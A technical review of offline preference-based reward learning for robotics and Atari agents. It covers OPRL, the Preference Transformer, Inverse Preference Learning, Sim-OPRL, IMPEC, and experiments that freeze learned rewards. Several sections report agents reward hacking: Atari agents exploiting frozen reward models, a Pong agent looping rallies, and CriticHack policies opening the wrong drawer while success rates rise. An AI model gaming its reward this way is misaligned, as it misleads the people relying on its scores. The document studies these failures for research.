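Shin and colleagues call their version of this pipeline Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL). It trains an ensemble of seven reward networks on a few random pairs of clips, then searches the recordings for pairs on which the networks disagree and has the teacher compare them. It trains the networks a little further after each round of answers. It labels the whole data set with rewards and trains a policy only after the last round. The main experiments train the policy with advantage-weighted regression (AWR).

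The method needs few answers on simple tasks. In Maze2D-Umaze, where the agent pushes a ball through a small maze, the method started with five random pairs and then added one pair at a time. After 15 answers, the policy performed nearly as well as one trained with the true reward for all million recorded steps. The reported HalfCheetah score used 200 answers, from 50 initial pairs and ten more in each of 15 rounds. A scripted teacher gave the answers in both tasks.

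The table scales the results so that a random policy scores 0 and AWR with the true reward scores 100. The "meaningless reward" is the better of two controls, which give either zero reward or the same average reward at every step. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Data set | Meaningless reward | Learned from random questions | Learned with OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 13 | 78 | 94 |
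| Maze2D-Medium | −11 | 72 | 86 |
| Flow (merging traffic) | −73 | 110 | 89 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 80 | 96 | 114 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 97 | 102 | 103 |
| Hopper, medium | 104 | 90 | 94 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 108 | 98 | 98 |

In the mazes and the traffic task, the agent clearly learned something from the comparisons. On the two Hopper sets, the learned reward did slightly worse than a meaningless one. Shin and colleagues kept HalfCheetah-random as a suitable test because the meaningless reward lost 20% of the possible gain, but a gap that small makes it hard to tell a good reward model from a mediocre one.

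The scores also depend on the offline algorithm. Replacing AWR with conservative Q-learning (CQL), another common choice, lowered OPRL's scores on the two mazes to 55 and 33.

Better evidence comes from tasks that the recordings never show in full. In an open maze, the recorded agent only travelled between random points, yet OPRL learned from one researcher's comparisons to circle the maze anticlockwise. It joined pieces of different journeys to do this. In another test, OPRL learned from 1,000 random runs of CartPole, a cart with a pole hinged to it. On average, the pole stood upright for 23 of the 200 steps in the recordings and 111 under the learned policy. When the teacher preferred anticlockwise spinning instead, the pole spun that way for an average of 72 steps in the recordings and 190 under the learned policy. A reward that ignored the teacher could not have produced both behaviours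 from the same recordings.

Shin and colleagues also recruited six people, who each answered 100 questions about the medium maze. The policy scored 122.6 with 15 answers chosen from the pooled set and 134.6 with the true reward. With 15 answers picked at random, it scored 122.5, so the labels were useful, but how the answers were chosen made almost no difference.

### Why a meaningless reward can work

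Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, had already reported that trivial rewards often suffice. With AWR the reason is visible in the formula that trains the policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a|s)\, \exp\left(\frac{R_{s,a}-V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $R_{s,a}$ is the return that followed action $a$ in the recording, $V(s)$ is the estimated return from that state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy favours better-than-average actions. If every reward is zero, $R_{s,a}$ and $V(s)$ are also zero, so each recorded action gets the weight $e^0 = 1$. The policy then copies the recordings, which is enough if an expert made them.

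Training with a constant positive reward can work better than copying the recorded actions. Suppose each step earns 1, and two recorded Hopper runs reach similar states, after which one lasts 900 more steps and the other 300. AWR gives more weight to the actions in the longer run. Since a Hopper run ends when the robot falls, the longer run is usually the better one, so the agent improves without any information about the task.

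In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) extended this explanation to pessimistic algorithms in general. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on data whose rewards they had replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. On several data sets, the agents outperformed both the recorded behaviour and a policy trained to imitate it, and a few outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

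Their theory says that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem. Given a wrong reward $\tilde r$, it looks for

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c} \le 0,$$

where $V^\pi$ is the policy's expected discounted total and the cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 for any state and action that the data do not cover and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises the reward it was given, but only among policies that remain on familiar ground for the long run. Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct. If all such policies happen to be good ones, the reward hardly matters.

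In a small grid world, for example, the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. In the recordings, every run that touched lava stopped at once, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic learner gives a low value to whatever follows the end of a recording, so it prefers the key, the only place where it can avoid that end indefinitely. Agents trained on the zero, random and negated rewards all learned the same route to the key, while an agent trained to copy the recorded behaviour failed.

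Data sets differ in how much they help in this way. Li and colleagues propose to measure it with

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}, J_{\text{neg}}),\, 0\}},$$

where $\hat J^*$ is the estimated best return and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three agents earns 90, the measure is 10. If that agent earns only 20, it is 1.25, and the reward matters a great deal.

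Hopper and Walker data often have a strong bias of this kind because bad runs end early. The bias is weaker in their "medium-replay" sets, which mix behaviour from many stages of an agent's training and so give a new agent many ways to stay within what the data covers. HalfCheetah runs all last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate how well the agent performed, and training with wrong rewards mostly produced agents no better than the recorded behaviour. Goal-based tasks in Meta-World had a bias because successful runs ended with a signal that the agent could treat as lasting success.

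The apparent conflict between the HalfCheetah result and the 97 in the table above arises because AWR gained so little from the true reward on that set that imitating the recordings worked almost as well. The same recordings can be a real test of a learned reward if the algorithm makes more use of the reward. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward lowered AWR's return by about 5%, from 4,138 to 3,935, while CQL's return fell from 5,603 to 1,145.

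A high score for a query-free method is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is good, unless the same algorithm does badly on the same recordings with a meaningless reward. Li and colleagues recommend running that control routinely.

Varied recordings are a better test and let the teacher's answers shape the policy more, as in the open maze. For the same reason, errors in the reward also affect the policy more. Narrow recordings limit the damage from a bad reward, but if they lean towards behaviour that people dislike, relabelling them with a better reward may not correct it.

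### The Preference Transformer

Much work on this pipeline tries to get more out of the same answers. The Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues replaces the Bradley-Terry formula's plain sum of rewards with a weighted one:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^0_t\, \hat r^0_t + \exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t}.$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the clip up to step $t$, while the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. The weights in a clip add up to 1. Suppose a simulated ant takes two good steps, worth 1 each, and then flips onto its back, worth −4. Equal weights give a weighted sum of −0.67. Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give −3, which is closer to the judgement of someone who mainly noticed the flip. In the AntMaze experiments, the learned weights rose sharply when the ant flipped or turned towards the goal.

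The network is a transformer, the architecture used in large language models. One stage processes the clip in order and computes the rewards, then an attention layer processes all the steps together and computes the weights. When the policy trains, it receives only $\hat r_t$, which is computed from the most recent steps.

Kim and colleagues answered the questions themselves, arguing that robot tasks need expert judges. They gave between 100 and 1,000 answers per data set, which took at most ten minutes for most sets but one to two hours for each of the large mazes and medium-expert locomotion sets. They picked the pairs at random and trained every policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a widely used offline algorithm.

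The Preference Transformer averaged 49 on the four AntMaze sets, compared with 20 for an ordinary reward model and 24 for an older kind of network with memory. IQL with the true reward reached 59. All these agents learned from the same recordings with the same algorithm, so the differences must come from the rewards. On the Walker medium-expert set, every reward model scored between 108 and 110 and the true reward scored 108, so that set can't show which reward model is better.

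A reward that depends on history also makes some new goals possible. With such a reward, a Hopper learned to do double backflips from 300 human answers. An agent whose reward depended only on the current state and action did not, presumably because these don't show how many rotations it has completed.

### Inverse Preference Learning

Hejna and Sadigh (2023) instead removed the reward network in *Inverse Preference Learning*. They object that the Preference Transformer's rewards depend on history, while the algorithm that trains the policy assumes they don't. More generally, a separate reward network adds settings to tune, and its errors carry over into the critic and then the policy.

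Their method, IPL, relies on the fact that a critic already contains a reward. For a given policy, the critic's value $Q$ satisfies the Bellman equation $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, which says that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging gives

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

If an action has a value of 10, the next state has a value of 9 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the implied reward is $10 - 8.91 = 1.09$. IPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the critic until the rewards predict the teacher's answers. It alternates these adjustments with the value update of an ordinary offline algorithm, so that the critic's values also approach those of the best policy.

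The comparisons don't fix the reward's zero point, so the implied rewards, and with them the critic's values, could grow without limit. IPL therefore penalizes the squared implied rewards. Without this penalty, its score on Hopper medium-replay fell from 74 to 10.

Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on eight of Kim and colleagues' data sets, using the same human answers. They also rebuilt the ordinary reward model, tuned it more carefully, and trained both it and IPL on random sub-sections of the labelled clips to get more training examples. The last four rows show success rates, in percent, for a robot arm lifting a cube or moving a can. The recordings for these tasks came from either skilled operators or a mixed group.

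| Data set | True reward | Ordinary reward model, Kim et al. | Ordinary reward model, retuned | Preference Transformer | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.1 | 11.6 | 70.2 | 84.5 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 73.6 | 57.8 | 103.0 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 73.1 | 72.1 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 107.8 | 108.3 | 109.1 | 110.1 | 108.5 |
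| Lift, skilled | 96.8 | 84.8 | 98.8 | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Lift, mixed | 86.8 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| Can, skilled | 74.5 | 68.0 | 76.4 | 69.7 | 74.8 |
| Can, mixed | 56.3 | 47.5 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 57.6 |
| Average | 81.5 | 67.6 | 83.7 | 79.2 | 79.2 |

IPL and the Preference Transformer tie on average, although IPL has less than a tenth as many parameters and its results varied less between runs. The retuned ordinary model beats both. The Preference Transformer's original lead on these eight sets was therefore due in large part to a weak baseline. The comparison leaves out AntMaze, where the Preference Transformer's lead was largest and where remembering the ant's path is more clearly useful.

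In further tests on Meta-World, a scripted teacher labelled between 500 and 4,000 pairs, and the agents trained only on the clips in those pairs. IPL's success rate rose over that range from 62% to 97% on Drawer Open and from 35% to 66% on Sweep Into. An ordinary reward model did about as well, reaching 95% and 71%. Neither method got above 6% on Assembly. These success rates are the peaks of the average learning curves, and a user without the true reward couldn't tell where the peaks were. The numbers of labelled pairs also aren't comparable with the budgets of query-driven methods, because agents in those methods had to discover useful behaviour before anyone could compare it.

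IPL's main weakness is that its implied reward keeps changing while the policy trains, as the reward does in query-driven methods, even though IPL receives no new answers. On some data sets, its performance peaked early and then declined.

Later query-free methods include Zhou and Biyik's subspace filter and *Video-Based Optimal Transport*, both from 2026.

### Questions about simulated behaviour

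OPRL can only show the teacher recorded behaviour. Sim-OPRL, developed by Pace and colleagues, shows clips from a learned simulator, so the teacher judges behaviour that a good policy might produce. The algorithm trains one candidate policy for each network in its reward ensemble and runs them all in the simulator. It then has the teacher compare two clips from different policies, choosing the pair for which the networks' predictions of the teacher's preference differ most.

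The candidates seek high reward but pay a penalty for entering situations that the simulator predicts poorly, since answers about impossible events would be wasted. After the last question, the algorithm trains the final policy on a lowered reward,

$$\hat r - \lambda_1 d_1 - \lambda_2 d_2,$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ measure disagreement within the ensembles that predict the reward and the environment's response, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each kind of disagreement counts. The agent was curious about the reward while it could still ask, and becomes cautious when it can't.

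The table shows how many answers each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, averaged over six runs with a scripted teacher. The last column is for a method whose queries are about behaviour in the real environment.

| Task | OPRL | Sim-OPRL | Real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 71 | 50 | 36 |
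| Treating simulated sepsis | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Using simulated clips reduced the number of answers needed by about a quarter on the easier tasks and about two thirds on the sepsis task. The method with access to the real environment needed even fewer, both because it could ask better questions and because it used its new experience to improve its model of the environment. Sim-OPRL had to learn its model from the recordings alone.

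The recordings still limit Sim-OPRL. In a small test problem, it needed more answers when there was less recorded behaviour or when that behaviour was further from optimal. Recordings of only optimal behaviour also caused problems, because the reward is hard to learn from comparisons without variety. Simulated clips have another advantage in medicine, because doctors can judge invented cases instead of patients' records.

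### Accurate rewards and bad policies

A policy that trains by acting in the environment can reach situations the recordings don't cover, exposing errors in the learned reward that an offline algorithm would have hidden. Tien and colleagues trained their robot policies this way, and the policies failed even though the learned rewards predicted over 90% of new comparisons correctly. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the spinning policy an average of 45 and a policy that actually reached the target 3.4, while their true returns were −43 and −5.6, respectively.

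The network had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the recordings. It ranked the folded arm higher only when the arm was also spinning at speeds that no recording contained, so test comparisons drawn from the same kind of behaviour as the recordings could not reveal the error.

Irrelevant inputs made the failures worse. The true reward in the reaching task depends on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. Removing more of these inputs steadily improved performance. This didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

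Missing inputs can do as much damage. In one version of the feeding task, the reward model's inputs left out the food, and the policy spilled what was on the spoon and then brought it empty to the patient's mouth. It succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the inputs included everything relevant. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99% of the time, so those inputs were enough for doing the task but not for learning its reward.

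More data and larger networks did not fix the poor performance on the hardest task, scratching an itch, where the true reward depends on a combination of contact, movement and force. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened. This input is a strong hint, since someone must first define what counts as a scratch.

Imperfect teachers also led to far worse policies, even though the rewards learned from them predicted new comparisons at least as well as rewards learned from a perfect teacher. These teachers either answered with Bradley-Terry randomness or skipped pairs of poor clips. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Skipping such pairs did little harm in the query-driven *B-Pref* tests. The tasks differ, but one possible reason is that when a query-driven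 agent starts behaving badly, it creates new clips of that behaviour, which the teacher can compare with better ones.

Tien and colleagues located the errors by measuring the distance between learned and true rewards on two sets of states. Rewards learned from noisy teachers were closer to the true rewards than those learned from a perfect teacher on the states used to train the reward model, but further from them on the states the policies later visited.

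OPRL's results contain a milder example, in which the policy stayed within the recorded data. In the medium maze, a reward model trained on questions with high information gain correctly predicted 82% of held-out comparisons, against 69% for one trained on random questions. The resulting policies scored almost the same, at 71 and 72 respectively.

Offline algorithms benefit from staying near the data, but Tien and colleagues' penalty for leaving the data made matters worse because it came from another learned network, a discriminator, which the agent also found ways to exploit. An offline algorithm can't search for such loopholes in the environment because it doesn't interact with the environment during training. None of these studies compares online and offline training on the same learned reward, which would show how much protection the offline step provides.

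### Reward confusion and IMPEC

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this failure and a remedy that needs no queries during policy training. In three of the benchmark's six grid-world tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In most recordings the agent stops only at the goal, so still water predicts success. A confused reward model then rewards the agent for standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal usually has the same position or colour in training but not in testing.

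The researchers limited runs with low returns to 10% of the data because they reasoned that people avoid recording costly failures. This limit makes confusion more likely, since failures are needed to distinguish the real goal from features that usually occur with it.

IMPEC sorts runs into a single ranking. It picks the run whose place in the ranking would be most informative about the reward, then finds that place through a series of comparisons. IMPEC assumes that preferences are transitive, so each placement also determines how the run compares with every other run in the ranking. A ranking of 30 runs, the maximum in the experiments, contains 435 pairs, but ordinary binary sorting needs at most about 120 answers to build it. IMPEC can use fewer by using its reward model to estimate roughly where a run belongs.

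Each method could use 300 answers on the simpler tasks, and IMPEC used half of them for sorting. PPO then trained policies in the environment. The table shows average true returns over five runs.

| Task | Random comparisons | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 18.1 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 11.8 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 17.7 |
| Lava, goal moves | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.7 |

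The gains on the first four tasks are large but uncertain, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.10. The last two tasks show no reliable difference. Much of the average gain comes from avoiding complete failures. In a separate test with 25 runs, 2 failed with IMPEC and 6 with random comparisons, but chance could plausibly explain the difference (p = 0.08).

Collecting more answers also reduces confusion, without any special method. Random comparisons gave equally consistent results with 1,500 answers, five times IMPEC's total budget, but some runs still failed with 900.

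If a teacher gives one wrong answer, IMPEC can put a run in the wrong place in its ranking and then derive many wrong comparisons from it. Chen and colleagues name this as a likely weakness, and they kept the error rate low in their tests. IMPEC also ranks only runs that already exist. If the water in every recording were still at the goal and nowhere else, the reward model could not distinguish still water from the goal, even with a perfect ranking.

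## Experiments that stop the questions or freeze the reward

Tien and colleagues' robots failed when trained on rewards learned from a fixed set of comparisons, but their experiments did not test whether asking more questions during training would have helped. A fair test would change only when the questions stop, keeping the task, the learning algorithm and the number of answers the same. Three experiments come close. Christiano and colleagues moved all their questions to the start of training. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, let a query-driven run finish, froze its reward model and trained a new agent on it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, also trained new agents on frozen rewards, but varied how long the original agent trained between questions.

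In all three experiments, a policy trains on a reward that no longer changes. The experiments differ in what the labelled clips show and in which policy trains on the reward learned from them.

| Experiment | Clips that the teacher compared | Policy trained on the fixed reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | from the start of training only | the original agent | poor scores and strange behaviour |
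| Ibarz and colleagues | from a whole training run | a new agent | much worse on three of nine games, significantly better on none |
| McKinney and colleagues | from whole runs of 1 to 8 million steps | new agents | longer runs gave better original agents but worse new ones |

A retraining test trains a new policy from scratch on a frozen reward model and scores it by the true reward. The Ibarz and McKinney teams ran such tests. The 2017 experiment has no second agent, so it can't show whether a new agent could reuse the reward, but it is the most direct test of whether an agent needs later questions.

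### Asking everything at the start

Christiano and colleagues called their variant "no online queries". On the robot tasks, the scripted teacher gave 700 answers per run, as in the normal method, but gave them all at the beginning. The normal method used only about 175 answers on the untrained policy and the other 525 on later behaviour. On Atari, the normal method used 5,500 answers and the variant 5,000, a difference probably too small to explain much. The results are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games.

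The variant performed poorly. The researchers think this is because a policy visits different states as it learns, so a reward model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. A policy that maximises this part can behave oddly. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of movements.

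In Pong, a reward model trained only on early clips can miss part of the reward. An untrained player misses most balls, so these clips probably contain many lost points and hardly any won ones. A reward model can fit them by giving −1 for a lost point and nothing for a won one. Under that reward, an endless rally and a 21–0 victory both total 0. The agent has no reason to try a winning shot, and it has a reason to avoid one that risks a miss. If the teacher were still answering questions, a few points won by accident during these rallies would be enough to produce clips that the teacher preferred.

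The variant's task was easier in one respect, because its reward never changed while the policy trained. But the lack of feedback on later behaviour evidently outweighed this benefit.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers' claim that feedback in general has to be interleaved with training. It compares later questions with questions about a beginner's behaviour, which give a query-free method about the worst coverage it could have. Seven hundred answers about more varied clips, such as T-REX's recordings or those from PEBBLE's exploration phase, might have worked much better. To separate the timing of the questions from the variety of the clips, an experiment would need a third group in which all the answers were given in advance but covered a wide range of behaviour.

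### Freezing the reward from a successful run

Ibarz and colleagues tested a reward with far better coverage. Their agents learned nine Atari games, starting by imitating an expert's recorded play. The reward model then learned from 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them before the main training and the rest at a falling rate over 50 million steps. A scripted teacher gave most of the answers. For the frozen-reward experiment, the researchers took the reward model from the best run on each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch for another 50 million steps.

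The new agents did not do significantly better than the original agents on any game, and they did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The set-up should have favoured the new agents, because their reward reflected all 6,800 answers from the first step, while the original agents began with a reward based on 500. The researchers had also picked the reward model whose own agent scored highest.

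On those three games, the learning curves show reward hacking. The total predicted reward climbs steeply while the game score collapses. The agents had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but that earned few points in the game.

All three games are hard to explore, and in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye points are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none. The scripted teacher then declares a tie, and the reward model learns little. The researchers also point to timing, since the predicted rewards generally tracked the game score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over a 25-step clip.

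Suppose picking up a key earns points and the reward model spreads this reward over the steps before the pickup. Every clip that contains the whole approach and the pickup still gets a higher total than a clip without them, so the error can't be detected from the teacher's answers. A mistake of this kind does little harm until a policy learns to exploit it, in this case by walking towards the key, backing away and approaching again to collect the approach reward indefinitely.

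### Why the original agents didn't do the same

The original agents trained on earlier versions of the same reward models without getting permanently stuck in such loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the continuing questions. Once a bad habit takes up much of the agent's time, it appears in the clips, the teacher ranks it low and the next version of the reward model penalises it. They compare the process to adversarial training, in which one network keeps finding examples that another gets wrong. In some query-driven runs, the score dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the teacher made mistakes, but they found lasting reward hacking only when the reward was frozen.

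Frequent changes to the reward model may also have protected the original agents. The researchers refitted it every 100,000 steps, or one five-hundredth of the training run, which left an agent little time to perfect a trick that depended on one version's quirks. The new agents trained for 50 million steps on a single version. Refitting the model repeatedly on old answers alone would show how much of the protection comes from the teacher's new answers and how much from the changing reward.

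The published schedule implies that the answers also became sparse, falling from about 50 new comparisons per 100,000 steps early on to about 5 near the end. Five comparisons can correct a habit that takes up half the agent's time, because about half of the randomly chosen pairs would compare it with something else, but they would probably not include a habit that appears in 1% of clips. This kind of protection therefore works best against hacking that is frequent and easy to see.

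Continuing to ask questions can't correct a teacher's mistake about the goal. In Breakout and Pong runs where human annotators kept answering questions, they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. As a result, the agent sometimes earned more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. The learned reward was roughly right from the annotators' point of view, but judged by the game's score, the agent's behavior looks much like reward hacking.

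Later questions also don't supply information that comparisons can't convey. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the query-driven agent averaged about 500 points, while an agent trained with the same algorithm on the true reward reached 12,400. The query-driven agent never learned to surface for air. One reason was that the researchers had replaced the signal that a game had ended with a small penalty, which was less than the agent gained from extra time spent shooting. Another was that comparisons don't convey how much more valuable it is to bring all the divers to the surface than to hit another enemy.

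The frozen-reward experiment used one reward model per game. It shows that a reward from a successful run can fail badly when reused, but three failures in nine games are too few to estimate how often this happens. It also shows that the original agent's score is a poor guide to the quality of the reward, since these rewards came from the best-scoring runs.

### Retraining on HalfCheetah

McKinney and colleagues changed one thing at a time to look for a cause. They used HalfCheetah, where the true reward is essentially forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and a method close to PEBBLE but without its exploration phase. A scripted teacher compared 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of 50-step clips, in 50 rounds of 40, and answered with Bradley-Terry probabilities.

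The researchers varied only how much the agent trained between rounds. Total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, or from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. For each setting, they ran the whole procedure ten times, froze the ten resulting reward models, and trained five new agents on each, for a total of 50 retraining runs.

The original agents did better with more training, as expected, but the new agents did worse. The reward models from the best original agents were the worst for new agents to learn from, although every reward model had received the same number of answers.

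The labelled clips suggest why. In a run with 1 million steps, they covered the range from poor to good running fairly evenly, but in a run with 8 million steps, nearly all of them showed good running. If the agent needed half a million steps to learn to run well, about 1,000 of the 2,000 comparisons would fall within that period in the shorter run, but only about 125 in the longer one. The reward model in the longer run would then learn mostly to tell a fast gait from a slightly faster one, with very little information about how to get from twitching to a first stride.

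The original agent no longer needs that early guidance by the time the model has lost it, if the model ever learned it properly. A new agent starts with random movements and needs it immediately. McKinney and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis, and the data on coverage fit it, but they did not test it, for example by adding clips of poor running to the long runs.

In a 10-by-10 grid where the agent has to reach a corner, more training between questions did no comparable harm, and the new agents did slightly better than the original ones. A statistical measure of the distance between the learned and true rewards still got worse after 400,000 steps, which would have wrongly suggested a problem. The researchers suspect that a gradual decline can't happen in a small grid because the agent either finds the best policy or fails to explore at all.

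### False peaks and ensembles

Another experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows how a frozen reward can fail in a place where the original agent rarely goes. The environment is a 20-by-20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in one room, called the inside. Original agents soon learn to stay there, so few of the labelled clips show the outside room, and the reward model's predictions for it are mostly guesswork.

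With a single reward network, some of these guesses were higher than any reward inside. The original agents rarely ran into these false peaks. For the retraining test, the researchers computed a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward. Such a policy will find a peak wherever it is. Some of the new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

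Averaging five networks removed the problem, and every new policy did at least as well as the original agent over 20 repetitions. Averaging dilutes one network's mistake. Suppose the true reward inside is 10 and one network wrongly gives 12 to an outside square. If the other four give it 3, 4, 2 and 5, the average is 5.2 and the agent stays inside. If the networks' errors are unrelated and equal in size, averaging five networks cuts the typical error by a bit more than half.

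The ensemble made almost no difference to the scores of the original agents, which were trained alongside the reward. Anyone who compared the two designs by those scores, as is usual, would have concluded that the ensemble wasted computing power.

Averaging networks helps only when they make different mistakes. For example, five networks trained on the recordings from Tien and colleagues' feeding task would probably all learn the same wrong rule. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network, so an ensemble might have removed some of their loopholes. But the timing errors described above come from the labels, so they would tend to appear in every network.

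### A reward that works for one agent

In these experiments, continued questions protect the agent during training, but the resulting reward model can fail when someone else uses it. The two findings are compatible because a reward model in a query-driven run has to be accurate only about what the current policy does and might do next. It can be inaccurate about other behavior because the policy has already learned from earlier rewards. For example, an agent that already runs well doesn't need a reward that would help it learn to start.

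McKinney and colleagues argue that a method with this property hasn't really learned a reward. They would call it a way of learning a policy from preferences, with the reward model as a useful intermediate step. That description seems fair, but whether the property is a defect depends on the purpose. Someone who needs one robot to do one task in one place can keep the policy and discard the reward. But training a larger network later, switching to a better algorithm or moving to a new robot requires a reward that works without the policy it was trained with.

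Design choices that help the agent being trained may make the learned reward worse for retraining. QPA, which asks only about the latest few episodes, improved the agents in its own tests. However, it never returns to early behaviour, so its rewards might do worse in a retraining test than those of PEBBLE, which can still ask about old clips. This is a guess, but a retraining test could check it without asking the teacher more questions.

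Retraining doesn't always go badly. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained new SAC agents on frozen rewards learned with PEBBLE and with REED, their extension of PEBBLE. In REED, part of the reward network also learns to predict what happens after each action. This extra task uses all the agent's experience, including the many steps that no teacher has judged.

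On Walker, the new agents usually did slightly worse than the original agents with either kind of reward, which suggests mild overfitting to the original agent's behaviour. On Quadruped, new agents trained on plain PEBBLE rewards did worse, equally well or better, depending on the number of answers. With REED rewards and more than 200 answers, they did better than the original agents and learned faster than agents trained on the true reward.

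These results are much milder than those on HalfCheetah or the three Atari games. The PEBBLE rewards came from an ensemble of three networks and from runs that began with an exploration phase, and either could have helped. The tasks also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison which factor matters. Still, a query-driven run can produce a reusable reward on a standard walking task with a few hundred scripted answers.

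### Frozen rewards that seem to work

No direct replication of the three main experiments, with current algorithms and more runs, seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work in robotics is on ready-made reward models, which score a video of a robot against a written instruction. Developers use these models to improve robot policies without asking anyone further questions, so the training is query-free.

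In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two such frozen models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B. In the main task, a simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The researchers counted successes and "wrong-object failures", in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead. The initial policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points.

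| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

In the Atari games, the hacking was obvious from the score. Here the policy's success rate rose, so a developer who watched only that rate would have seen nothing wrong. The usual check on the reward model, which compares a random success with a random failure, would not have revealed the problem either, because Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong object, that fell to 54%, barely above chance.

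The explanation starts from a common form of training that rewards the policy but penalises it for moving far from its starting point. Its ideal result is

$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, \exp\big(R(\tau)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the initial policy's probability of producing run $\tau$, $R(\tau)$ is the run's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Runs with high scores become more common at the expense of those with low scores.

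A hypothetical policy succeeds 20% of the time, with a score of 0.8, opens the wrong drawer 15% of the time, with a score of 0.75, and achieves nothing the other 65% of the time, with a score of 0.2. With $\beta = 0.5$, successes rise to 38% and wrong drawers to 26%. The reward model ranks the three outcomes correctly, but the policy still opens the wrong drawer more often because doing so scores much higher than achieving nothing. Whether a flaw in a reward does damage depends on what else the policy does, which helps explain why a reward can work well for one agent and mislead another.

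The increase also appeared on a real robot arm, in 120 trials for each kind of policy. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure.

Luo and colleagues could predict the problem before training from the scores of the initial policy's runs. In a task with coloured cubes, they predicted which of three layouts would show the problem after Robometer training. The share of runs that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that layout and did not rise in the other two. They also found a fix that needs no labels. It redraws the video with every object that the instruction doesn't mention in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress.

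This is evidence that a frozen reward can be fixed without more questions when the designers know what kind of mistake to look for. The experiment had no group with continuing feedback. A person comparing clips from the partly trained policy would surely notice the wrong drawer, but we don't know how many answers it would take to correct the behavior.

### Several rounds of questions

The closest recent test of repeated questioning used language models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting comparisons of a small model's latest answers, refitting the reward model and training the language model to score well on it. A much larger reward model served as the scripted teacher. Each round used comparisons on 1,000 instructions, and they repeated most designs eight times.

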